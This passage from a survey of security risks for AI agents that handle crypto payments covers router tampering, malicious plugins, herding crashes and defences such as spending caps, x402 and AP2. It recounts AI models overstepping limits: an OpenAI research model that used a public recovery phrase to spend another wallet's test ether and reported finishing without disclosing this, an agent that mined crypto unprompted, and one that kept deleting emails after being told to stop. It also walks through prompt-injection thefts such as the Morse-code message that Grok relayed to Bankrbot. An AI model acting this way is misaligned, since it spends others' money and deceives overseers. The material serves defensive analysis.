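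Signed responses would therefore solve the problem of a router changing an action. They would not help if the model chose a bad payment because of a planted instruction, a false price or a corrupted memory, since the provider would sign that choice too. A signature also doesn't stop a router from copying a private key out of a request, although sign-c has an optional encryption layer for this. The main obstacle is adoption, since according to *The Cost of Proxies*, no major provider signed its tool calls in April 2026, and an agent's owner cannot add the provider's signature.

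*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a router that needs no help from the provider. AEGIS handles messages only inside an enclave, a part of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The agent's side checks which program is running in the enclave before sending it anything. In tests, AEGIS blocked all four types of router attack and added about six milliseconds per request. The router's operator must still be willing to install it, and the agent's owner must still trust the hardware and the provider. Connecting directly to the provider is simplest for an owner who doesn't need a router.

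### Compromised tools and plugins

A tool server can deceive an agent even when the model's command reaches it unchanged. Mao and colleagues explain that financial agents commonly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, for market data, trades and calls to smart contracts. Suppose an agent asks a server to prepare a swap of 100 USDC for ether. A malicious server could instead return a transaction that lets its operator spend all the USDC in the wallet. If the agent's software sends that transaction to the signer without decoding it, the owner could lose all the USDC even though the model chose a sensible swap.

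There is good evidence that malicious tools are in circulation. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a report by Koi Research on 341 malicious skills (plugins that give an agent new instructions or code) for OpenClaw. The number doesn't show how many people installed them or lost money. Legitimate tools can also become malicious. *The Cost of Proxies* recounts how attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular program for running routers, in March 2026. A compromised router can also swap the name of a software package in an installation command for a similar one that an attacker controls. The malicious package stays on the machine even after the owner stops using the router.

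There is much less evidence of stolen money. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for trading code in November 2024. The code sent the user's private key to a malicious web service, and within 30 minutes someone had emptied the wallet of about $2,500. The user ran the code themselves after several rounds of fixing errors, so this was not a theft from an autonomous agent. An agent that writes and runs its own code could make the same mistake with no person there to notice, if the code can read the key.

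### How Bankrbot carried out a message from Grok

The clearest example of theft through another agent is the Morse-code attack on Bankrbot mentioned earlier. On May 4, 2026, an attacker used it to take 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet on Base. Bankrbot is the agent of Bankr, a service that trades and transfers tokens in response to plain-language commands. xAI's Grok replies to people on X, where Bankrbot also takes commands.

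Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with Bankrbot, including Grok's. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's explanation that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Anyone on X could influence what Grok posted by asking it a question, so the wallet was much less secure than the account's password. The same rule may be reasonable for a person's account.

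CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack in four steps:

1. The attacker found that Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which gave it wider permission to transfer funds.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code, apparently with other unusual formatting.
3. Grok translated the message in a public reply, which tagged Bankrbot and told it to send the tokens.
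4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker.

The original message is no longer on X, so its exact wording is uncertain. CryptoSlate reports that the membership token was already in the wallet, whereas BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent it as a gift to activate the transfer function. Both could be true if the gift came some time before the message. If the attacker did send the token, the design had a second flaw, because a stranger could widen the permissions of someone else's wallet.

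Grok's account really did publish the command, so the attacker didn't need to steal a private key or forge a sender. Nor did the attacker have to imitate a trusted record, as in the data injection attacks described earlier. Bankrbot wrongly treated a post from the account as a decision to spend money, when Grok had only translated a stranger's text.

The developer known as 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok so that one language model could not pass a planted instruction to another. The developers did not carry this block over when they rewrote the agent. Testing whether the new version refused commands from Grok's account would have exposed the omission.

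The tokens were worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. The recovery depended on the recipient's cooperation.

Bankr then added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also reminded owners of existing controls, including limits on API keys (the credentials that programs use to give Bankr commands) and a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. Only the switch would have stopped this command, because it arrived through a public reply. But owners have to turn the switch on, so it is a weak safeguard for wallets that Bankr creates without their asking. CryptoSlate recommends fixed limits on recipients and amounts, which would work even if the agent misunderstood who had given the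 order.

### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On May 19, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It suspended swaps, transfers and the creation of new tokens, and promised to reimburse all losses. There is only poor evidence that this was another attack through Grok, although several news reports treated it as one.

The explanation that an interaction between Grok and Bankrbot allowed unauthorised signing seems to originate with Bankrbot itself. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) attributes it to Yu Xian, a co-founder of the security firm SlowMist, but his post, which the article reproduces in Chinese, quotes it from a reply by Bankrbot's account. Yu adds only that the attack appears to have targeted the two systems. Bankrbot's account is used both to publish company announcements and to run the agent, so a language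 model may have generated the explanation that reporters later presented as a security expert's finding.

Other details suggest that the attacker had private keys. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. A new wallet is necessary if an attacker has the old key, but it wouldn't fix an agent that obeys false commands. However, Bankr may have given this advice as a precaution, so it doesn't prove that the attacker had the keys.

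Estimates of the losses conflict as well.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The Merkle | At least $170,000 | Total loss from the 14 wallets |
| AMBCrypto | $150,000 | Total loss |
| Bitcoinist | Up to $150,000 | Loss from a single wallet, as users reported it |
| Bitcoinist, citing Yu | $440,000 | Holdings of three addresses linked to the attacker |

AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) may report one wallet's loss as the total. The Merkle may have combined the two events, since its figure is close to the value of the tokens taken on May 4 and its article also mentions Morse code. The $440,000 could include money from other thefts. Bitcoinist reported that nobody had confirmed the total.

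The news reports cite no technical post-mortem from Bankr. A post-mortem would need to show whether the 14 transfers followed commands to Bankrbot, and where those commands came from, or whether someone signed the transfers outside Bankr with stolen keys. Investigators can't tell these cases apart from the blockchain alone because the signatures would look the same. Until Bankr publishes such a post-mortem, the breach is weak evidence for attacks between agents.

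### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

In the May 4 theft, the instruction passed between agents only once, from Grok to Bankrbot. An instruction could travel further if each agent that received it passed it on. It might also gain credibility, because the next agent would receive it from a familiar agent rather than from the stranger who wrote it.

Whether the instruction spreads widely depends on how many agents receive it from each affected agent and how many of those obey and forward it. Suppose each affected agent contacts 10 others, and 5% of them obey and forward the instruction. Each affected agent then affects 0.5 more on average, and the instruction soon dies out, having affected about two agents in total. With 30 contacts, each affects 1.5 more on average, and the number can keep growing until few new agents are left. An instruction can therefore spread in a large enough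 network even if almost every agent ignores it.

The evidence for such chains is weaker than for the single step. The Insider reports that researchers found a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that let attackers insert commands into agents' sessions and take control of them through malicious skills. The flaw shows that a shared platform can expose many agents at once, but the report doesn't describe a chain of thefts. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate that agents on Virtuals' platform paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or verification. The estimate measures how much money was exposed and doesn't show how much was stolen.

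An agent can avoid acting on a stranger's command relayed by another agent if it treats other agents' messages as information and accepts spending orders only from accounts its owner has approved to give them. Bankr's renewed block rejects commands from only one known account, so Bankr could still act on a stranger's command if another chatbot with a Bankr wallet repeated it in public.

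## Mistaken and unauthorised spending without an attacker

An agent can lose or misuse money even when its inputs are genuine and nobody has tampered with its software. It may misjudge how much it owns, or decide that it can use money belonging to someone else. Several agents can also cause damage by making the same trade at the same time, even if each stays within its own limits.

### Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift

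On February 22, 2026, an agent named Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger about 52.4 million LOBSTAR, a joke token that other people had named after the agent. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had launched the agent a few days earlier. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn this into $1 million. LOBSTAR's creators assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. The agent then began sending small amounts of the token to X users who asked for help.

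One user asked for 4 SOL, then worth about $350, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent meant to send roughly $300 in LOBSTAR but sent its entire holding. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*:

1. A tool's name exceeded a length limit and crashed the agent's session before the software could save the conversation to long-term memory.
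2. Pash restarted the agent. It still had the files that described its personality and habits, but no record that it already owned 5% of the supply.
3. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR to give away, then checked its balance.
4. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed that it had just bought them all, and sent them.

The agent should have subtracted its earlier balance from the new one. Because it no longer had the earlier balance, it in effect treated that balance as zero and sent roughly 800 times the intended amount. The ledger's record of the purchase would have given the right number.

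HodlFM (2026) describes a different explanation, proposed by an X user called Branch. Blockchain software stores token amounts as whole numbers of a very small unit, so a program has to know where to put the decimal point. Branch suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and was wrong by three decimal places. This fits the amount the user had asked for, but it would be a strange coincidence if a thousand times the intended gift equalled everything the agent owned. Pash's account explains why the amount sent matched the agent's entire holding.

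Other people suspected a publicity stunt. The token's market value reached about $13 million within a day, and trading fees helped bring the agent's wallet to more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. These gains would give Pash a motive, but HodlFM found no confirmation that he had planned the transfer. Pash has an interest in how his own software is seen, but his explanation is the most detailed and fits the amount exactly, and in it he blames his own oversight. The agent's public explanation, that it had tried to send "four dollars", is less useful because it matches neither the request nor the purchase.

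News reports often put the loss at about $441,000, but ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* gives three separate figures.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paper value when the agent sent the tokens | About $250,000 |
| Paper value after publicity raised the price | About $442,000 |
| What the recipient got by selling them | About $40,000 |

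The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and received only 16% of the original paper value, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. The agent would have had the same difficulty, so $40,000 is a better estimate of the cash it could have raised quickly.

Pash had advised developers to shape an agent's desires instead of telling it what not to do. A cap on single transfers would have stopped this gift even if the agent did not remember its balance.

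Instructions can disappear from an agent's context as easily as balances. Simon Willison recorded a case on his weblog in which Summer Yue asked an agent built on OpenClaw, the same framework as Lobstar Wilde, to suggest emails to delete but wait for approval. The inbox was so large that the software shortened the conversation to save space and dropped the instruction to wait. The agent started deleting emails and continued after Yue told it to stop. A trading agent could lose an instruction such as "ask me before you sell" in the same way if the instruction exists only in the conversation.

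### OpenAI's test-wallet incident

Unlike Lobstar Wilde, which spent its own tokens, an internal OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent someone else's test ether on June 26, 2026. OpenAI had asked the model to update a prototype trading app and deploy its smart contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. Deployment costs a fee in test ether. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it might find.

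The model first tried to get free test ether from services for developers, but failed. It then tried recovery phrases, which are lists of words that wallet software uses to calculate private keys. Owners normally keep these phrases secret, but some phrases for testing are public, and anyone who knows one can spend from its accounts. The model wrote a script that derived accounts from common developer phrases and checked 362 addresses until it found one with enough test ether. It signed with that account's key, deployed the contracts and reported that it had finished the task, without mentioning the borrowed account or the spending.

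*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this on September 25, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs. Nothing on the blockchain could have shown that the payment was unauthorised, because it had a valid signature and looked like the owner's. Outsiders cannot easily find the transaction either. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* notes that OpenAI's public report redacts the address, the phrase and the amount, and that nobody has identified the owner.

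The owner lost little, because test ether has no market value. The model's reasoning is more worrying. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes parts of it. The model considered whether using the funds was ethical, then concluded that they were "effectively abandoned" because the phrase was public, and that Sepolia's ether was worthless anyway. It also guessed that the account belonged to an automated program. OpenAI criticised the model for relying on its own estimate of the harm instead of the account holder's permission.

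Only one of the model's two main reasons, that the tokens had no value, depends on the test network. The other was that public access meant the tokens had been abandoned. A model that reasons this way might also take money from an account on Ethereum's main network whose key was published by accident, though the owner has not given the money away. The incident doesn't establish the Free Press Journal's conclusion that the model would have taken real ether on the main network, because the tokens' lack of value was part of the justification, and the model might have left valuable ones alone.

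Spending caps would not have prevented the incident, because they limit what an agent can do with its owner's wallet, and this model used a stranger's key. OpenAI added safeguards to keep models off the live internet in similar cases, and expanded its monitoring to alert security staff if a model gets online without permission.

There is no good estimate of how often models overstep in this way. OpenAI's public tracker listed 19 incidents of various kinds in October 2026, but it includes only those the company found and chose to publish. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes a related case reported by an Alibaba-affiliated team. During training, the team's agent ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, which set off security alarms. Mining earns coins through computation, so whoever paid for the processors would have borne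 the cost.

### Many agents selling at once

Agents can also cause losses without any of them making an arithmetic mistake or exceeding its authority. Suppose 100 agents each hold 1,000 units of a token and have their owners' permission to sell them all, but nothing limits the agents' combined sales. The token trades only in a pool like the one in the false-price example, with 100,000 tokens and 100,000 USDC. Ignoring fees, an agent that sells alone receives about $990 and lowers the price from $1 to $0.98. If all 100 agents sell, the last one receives about $251 and the price ends at $0.25.

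Agents might sell together because they run on similar models and read the same prices and news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents doesn't cancel out their shared errors. They divide each agent's trade into a response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder r. If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the mean remainder across N agents is

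Var(r̄) = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. With these values, the formula gives a variance of about 0.011 for ten agents and 0.010 for a thousand. If the remainders were independent, the variance would fall from 0.0021 to 0.00002.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. If that is right, an owner gains little safety by choosing a model from a different company. However, the 21 pairs compared come from only seven models, so they overlap and the evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest.

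Acting alike can also improve a market. Ross and colleagues simulated trading in a single asset and used language models to replace traders who bought and sold at random. The more models took part, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. An earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), also found that prices in markets of language models usually settled near the true value, although some older models, such as GPT-3.5, pushed prices too high.

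The benefit disappeared when all of Ross and colleagues' agents read the same misleading commentary. In every round, eight comments claimed that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30% too high. In markets made up only of language models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The researchers wrote the comments to mislead, but an honest mistake shared by many analysts would look the same to the agents. Real commentary is rarely so unanimous, so this is close to a worst case.

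In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested what happens when agents react to a real fall in price. They first showed three models a series of market snapshots and recorded how often each one sold its 300 shares. They then simulated an hour of trading with up to 800 agents that bought and sold with the measured probabilities. Each agent decided every four minutes, roughly the time a popular open-source trading agent takes. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below the stock's true value.

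In two of the tests, the price fell because someone outside the group of agents sold a large number of shares. The table shows the deepest fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs.

| Agents in the market | After a sale of 120,000 shares | After a sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 based on GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 based on Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 10.8% |
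| 400 based on DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The DeepSeek model often sold after a sharp fall if its position was already losing money. Each sale lowered the price further and pushed other agents into a loss, so they sold too. Luna never sold in response to price changes alone, so 400 identical Luna agents did no harm. Varying the agents' instructions did not reliably help. When Wang and Saxena gave the Luna agents five different investor personalities, the larger fall grew from 9.2% to 12.7%, because the agents playing momentum traders sold as the price dropped.

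Stop-loss orders, a common precaution, made the price falls much worse. These orders sell a position automatically once its loss reaches a set level, and the first automatic sales triggered more. With stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, some of which began with a fake headline instead of a large sale. A limit that stopped an agent from trading once its loss reached 3%, but did not sell its shares, kept the larger fall at 9.2%.

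The percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions. Wang and Saxena measured only nine answers per model in each market situation, and their market resembles a thinly traded stock. When agents decided at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, the larger fall with DeepSeek agents was 13.3% instead of 17.3%. Mixing the three models reduced it to 12.8%. With twice as much buying from the other traders, the smaller sale lowered the price by only 2.2%, even with 400 DeepSeek agents.

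The concern that similar agents could all sell at once in blockchain markets still rests mainly on theory. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey from May, called this plausible but found no studies of its effect on markets at scale. The two simulations from September partly fill that gap, but neither used a blockchain or observed agents trading in a live market. Small trading pools and the lack of a blockchain-wide pause in trading would make the problem worse.

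Barton and colleagues' study of deployed trading agents provides some indirect evidence. The agents shared a list of fast-rising assets, which could push many of them towards the same purchase, but some models chose inconsistently, which would spread orders across assets. Neither result shows how agents would behave in a crash, when a model may only be able to choose whether to sell the token it already owns.

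## Limiting what an agent is allowed to spend

An owner can limit how much an agent loses to any trick or mistake, including ones the owner didn't foresee. Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce the limit, because a deceived model may fail to follow one that exists only in its instructions.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three US universities and two security groups, proposes treating a model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The model may request any action, but a component outside it, called a reference monitor, checks each request against a written policy before anything happens. A blocked payment does no harm, whether it came from an attacker's text or the model's own error. The paper recommends three mechanisms.

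**Separating instructions from data** would stop a model from following instructions in a web page or a token's name. Developers approximate this separation with delimiters and training. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past such defences, so it also relies on the other two mechanisms. Even with perfect separation, a forged fact could still give the agent the wrong recipient.

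**Least privilege** means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. An agent that buys market data needs to make small payments to a few sellers, but it doesn't need the ability to empty the wallet. The hard part is writing the policy, because owners describe tasks vaguely and nobody has a reliable way to turn those descriptions into formal rules. Payments are easier to restrict than most tasks because code can check an amount or a recipient without interpreting anything, though it can't check a rule such as "buy only useful data".

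**Information flow control** tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. A policy could accept a recipient's address from the owner's address book but never from a web page. It could also stop private data from leaving with a payment, which a spending cap would not do. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that the protocol does not sanitise the web address, description and reason in x402 requests, so a customer's name or email address can reach both the seller and the facilitator.

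A model mixes everything in its context, so the safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. Once an agent has read one web page, every payment it proposes counts as untrusted, and the owner has to allow exceptions, such as payments to an address that exactly matches one in the address book.

The paper supports its case with eleven real attacks on agents. Poor control of information flow contributed to all eleven, and excessive privileges to at least six. The analysis was done after the fact and mostly covers leaked data and hijacked software, so it doesn't show how well a payment agent built on these principles would withstand attack.

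The monitor also has to check every request, a condition security researchers call complete mediation. In one incident the paper discusses, OpenAI's test agents were not supposed to reach the open internet, but they sent requests through a shared service for software packages and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wallets have similar indirect routes that could let an agent bypass the monitor.

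### Who holds the key

The custody arrangement determines where an owner can enforce limits.

| Arrangement | What a thief needs | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the key | Access to the agent's software or machine | A copied key works without the agent's limits |
| A separate signer holds the key | A request that the signer accepts | A signer without rules of its own signs any well-formed request |
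| Several signers must agree | Approval from enough signers | Signers who rely on the same false information approve the same theft |
| A smart-contract account enforces rules | A transaction that the rules allow | Bugs, and anyone with the power to change the rules |

Signers can share control through a contract that requires separate signatures, such as two out of three. They can also each hold a share of one key and produce a signature together, so that no machine ever has the whole key. Extra signers help most when each decodes the transaction independently. The staff who approved the Bybit transfer all relied on the same altered web page.

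A smart-contract account keeps the money in a contract that accepts only the transactions its code allows. Algithami describes how ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard for such accounts, separates permission to transact from ownership of a key. Every computer that checks the blockchain applies the account's rules, so an attacker who takes over the agent's machine can't switch off those rules.

An owner can combine these arrangements, for example by keeping an offline key for changing the rules and giving the agent a key that can only make payments. A stranger should not be able to widen the agent's permissions by sending it something, as may have happened with a membership token in the first Bankr theft.

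### What each limit leaves open

A smart-contract account can accept a temporary key, called a session key, that has narrower powers than the owner's key. The owner can combine several limits on a session key.

| Limit | What it does | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary key | Restricts the agent to certain actions | Any permitted action, including by someone who steals the key |
| Allowlist | Permits only listed recipients, contracts or functions | Harmful use of something on the list |
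| Cap | Sets a maximum per payment or per period | Repeated payments below the maximum |
| Expiry | Ends the permission at a set time | Everything before that time |
| Revocation | Lets the owner end the permission early | Everything before the owner notices |
| Human approval above a threshold | Makes a person confirm large payments | Payments just below the threshold, and mistaken approvals |

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code that shows how an allowlist can fail. The agent could run the network command "ping" without asking its user. An attacker planted text instructing it to read secret credentials and include them in the name of the server to ping, so the ping sent them to the attacker. Similarly, an agent allowed to use a well-known exchange contract could swap its stablecoins for a worthless token from an attacker's pool. An allowlist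 for that contract should therefore specify which tokens the agent may buy and where the proceeds may go.

An agent that makes several payments at once can exceed its cap if the software checks them all against the total before recording any of them. The documentation for tx402, a Python package that limits x402 spending, describes a test for this problem that makes twenty simultaneous requests against a cap of five units. To pass the test, the software has to check the cap and reserve the money in a single step.

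### How much a thief can take

Suppose an agent may spend at most $500 per payment and $2,000 per day, and its owner takes three days to notice a theft. If the cap covers every route out of the wallet, then

maximum loss = daily cap × days before discovery = $2,000 × 3 = $6,000

The $500 payment limit doesn't reduce the $6,000 total, but it forces the thief to make at least 12 payments, which gives the owner more chances to notice. If the $2,000 daily cap resets at midnight, a theft that starts at 11 p.m. and lasts 72 hours spans four calendar dates, so the loss can reach $8,000. Applying the cap to every 24-hour period instead keeps the loss at $6,000.

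An unlimited token approval breaks the condition. To let an exchange or lending contract collect tokens, a wallet first tells the token's contract how much the other contract may take. Many apps request an unlimited amount so that the user has to approve only once. If the wallet holds $50,000 in USDC, the theft could happen as follows:

1. A malicious site persuades the agent to approve the attacker's contract for an unlimited amount of USDC.
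2. The approval moves no money, so a cap that counts only transfers records $0.
3. The attacker's contract tells the USDC contract to transfer the whole $50,000.
4. The USDC contract checks the approval, not the wallet's daily cap, and makes the transfer.

The attacker can also take later deposits. Cancelling the agent's temporary key doesn't prevent this, because the USDC contract stores the approval and the owner has to cancel it there. The wallet's rules could restore the $6,000 limit by rejecting unlimited approvals and counting the full amount of each limited approval as already spent.

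Keeping little money in the wallet is a simpler precaution. A wallet that holds $3,000 and doesn't refill automatically can't lose more than that, whatever method a thief uses.

### What an x402 signature proves

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, set out the steps of an x402 payment:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a price reading.
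2. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the amount, token, blockchain, receiving address and deadline.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment authorisation, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator to verify the authorisation and then to settle the payment.
5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain.
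6. The server delivers the price reading after the facilitator reports that the payment has settled.

In the usual scheme, the signature covers the payer, recipient, amount, period of validity and a one-time number. x402's *Exact Scheme* explains that the facilitator therefore can't send the money anywhere else. In an example from Avalanche's documentation, the signature is valid for 65 seconds. Another scheme, which Cloudflare documents as "upto", authorises a maximum and sets the final charge at settlement, so a careful spending cap would count the full maximum until then.

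The signature proves that someone with the key authorised this transfer, but not that the owner wanted the purchase or that the payment fits a budget. The x402 specification places "client-side budget management" out of scope, so the agent's developer has to add it. A draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF (2026) would define a signed budget for agents. x402 and other payment systems could check this budget, but would still handle the payment themselves.

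A daily cap in a smart-contract account can miss x402 payments. The token's contract moves the money after calling the account to check the signature, and the account can't update its records during that call, so it can't add the payment to the day's total. The signer has to keep the total instead, or the owner can set aside a small separate balance for x402.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks with more than 25,000 payment requests, mainly on local and test networks, and checked some of them on four live services.

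| Attack | Result | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Server delivers before the payment is final | Payment failed after delivery in up to 5.18% of cases, even with an honest facilitator | Seller |
| An observer submits the signed payment first | The agent paid, but the server refused to deliver | Buyer |
| Reuse of one payment | 248 deliveries for one payment on a live service | Seller |
| A web cache stores paid content | The cache gave it away in every test with the nginx server | Seller |
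| Misleading descriptions in a catalogue of sellers | One server attracted 71.8% of agents' choices | Buyer and honest sellers |

Most of these attacks cheat sellers. A spending cap limits how much a buyer can lose to a misleading seller, but it can't detect the deception, because the agent did choose to pay the seller's address.

### How AP2 records the user's permission

AP2, which Google introduced in 2025, records what the user allowed, which is part of what x402 leaves out. The two can work together, since AP2's sample code includes purchases that an agent pays for through x402.

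The protocol uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate sets limits in advance, while a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe a purchase in the user's absence:

1. The shopping agent drafts open mandates, which might specify acceptable shoes, permitted shops and a budget.
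2. A trusted surface, meaning a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows them to the user. After the user approves, it signs them and ties them to the agent's key.
3. The agent finds a suitable pair, and the shop signs a checkout listing the items and price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of this checkout, so nobody can apply them to another one.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the payment method, checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and issues a credential for this purchase.
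6. The shop checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor checks the credential and takes the payment. Both return signed receipts.

If the user is present, the trusted surface shows the finished cart instead, and the user approves the closed mandates directly. If a shop is unsure whether a purchase is within the user's limits, it can ask for the user to come back and approve it.

| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves uncertain |
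|---|---|---|
| Shop's signature on the checkout | The shop offered these items at this price | Whether the description is true |
| User's signature on closed mandates | The user approved this cart and payment | Whether planted text influenced what the agent put in the cart |
| User's signature on open mandates | The user approved these limits | Whether the limits express what the user wanted |
| Agent's signature on closed mandates | The authorised agent chose this purchase | Whether the user would have chosen it |

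In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf. The signature then proves only that the company vouches that the user approved, so each shop has to decide whether to trust the company.

The mandates can be narrow. An example in AP2's documentation permits the purchase of one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop and expires after an hour. However, AP2 requires the agent itself not to reuse an open mandate after a successful purchase, even though AP2's designers treat agents as potential attackers. A compromised agent might use a $200 mandate at two shops and spend $400, unless the credential provider has a record of the first purchase.

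### Attacks on AP2

Planted text can influence a purchase before anyone signs for it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) made this argument with early attacks on a shopping agent, but only in ten trials of one task. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested three attacks more thoroughly, using the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The attacker in each was a shop that controlled its own product descriptions.

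| What the product description did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to fetch another user's payment details | 90% |
| Told the agent to build a cart that differed from what the user had seen | 56% |
| Made a claim about stock or the product's origins that favoured a more expensive item | 73.3% |

The agent looks up payment details before any mandate exists, so no limit in a mandate can prevent the first attack. The claim about stock or origins contains no instruction and leaves the cart consistent. It worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, but it succeeded only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company. Better training may therefore help, though a buyer can't easily tell which models have had it.

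AP2's designers expect some agents to follow planted instructions and rely on the limits in mandates to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits, so developers who start from it have to add them. A $200 budget would still not stop an agent from choosing a $190 product over an equally good $120 one.

Louck and colleagues also propose a defence, A-VIP, which prevents the agent from accessing other users' account details and compares the cart with the listing the user saw. It blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchase. For the third, it can only prompt the user to confirm spending that the original request didn't authorise.

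*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rates eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so the researchers built their own test system. The attacks on AP2 are therefore laboratory results and don't show how often thefts would occur in real use.

The broadest check of both protocols is *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It models x402, AP2, the Machine Payments Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (unrelated to Virtuals' similarly named system) mathematically, using Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of messages that break a security rule. The analysis found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. For example, x402's rules for the Cardano blockchain let a server deliver before a payment is confirmed,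 although the payment may later disappear. The models show what the written rules allow, and real software may be stricter. Jiang and colleagues confirmed ten of the findings with working code or more detailed traces.

### What ERC-8004 specifies

Mao and colleagues wrote in their April 2026 survey that ERC-8004 gives agents spending limits and a way to revoke their authority. The standard's own text contains neither. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines three public registries:

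- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry records clients' scores from 0 to 100.
- The validation registry records the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

*ERC-8004* describes payments as "orthogonal to this protocol and not covered here". An agent can list a wallet address in its file, but the standard doesn't control what that wallet does. The standard's only revocation function lets a client withdraw feedback. The original draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) also excluded payment systems such as x402, so the survey wasn't describing an earlier version. A guide from September 2026 (Singh, 2026) still describes the same three registries.

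ERC-8004 does not cap an agent's spending. Its registries could help an owner decide which sellers to put on an allowlist, but according to the standard, someone with many false identities can inflate an agent's reputation. ERC-8004 also can't guarantee that an agent's advertised services work or are harmless.

### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

People use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, so strict limits can remove much of the benefit. An allowlist stops an agent from using a better seller it has just found, and a low cap may make it miss a good trade. CaMeL's strict tracking of data sources had a similar drawback in Choi and colleagues' test.

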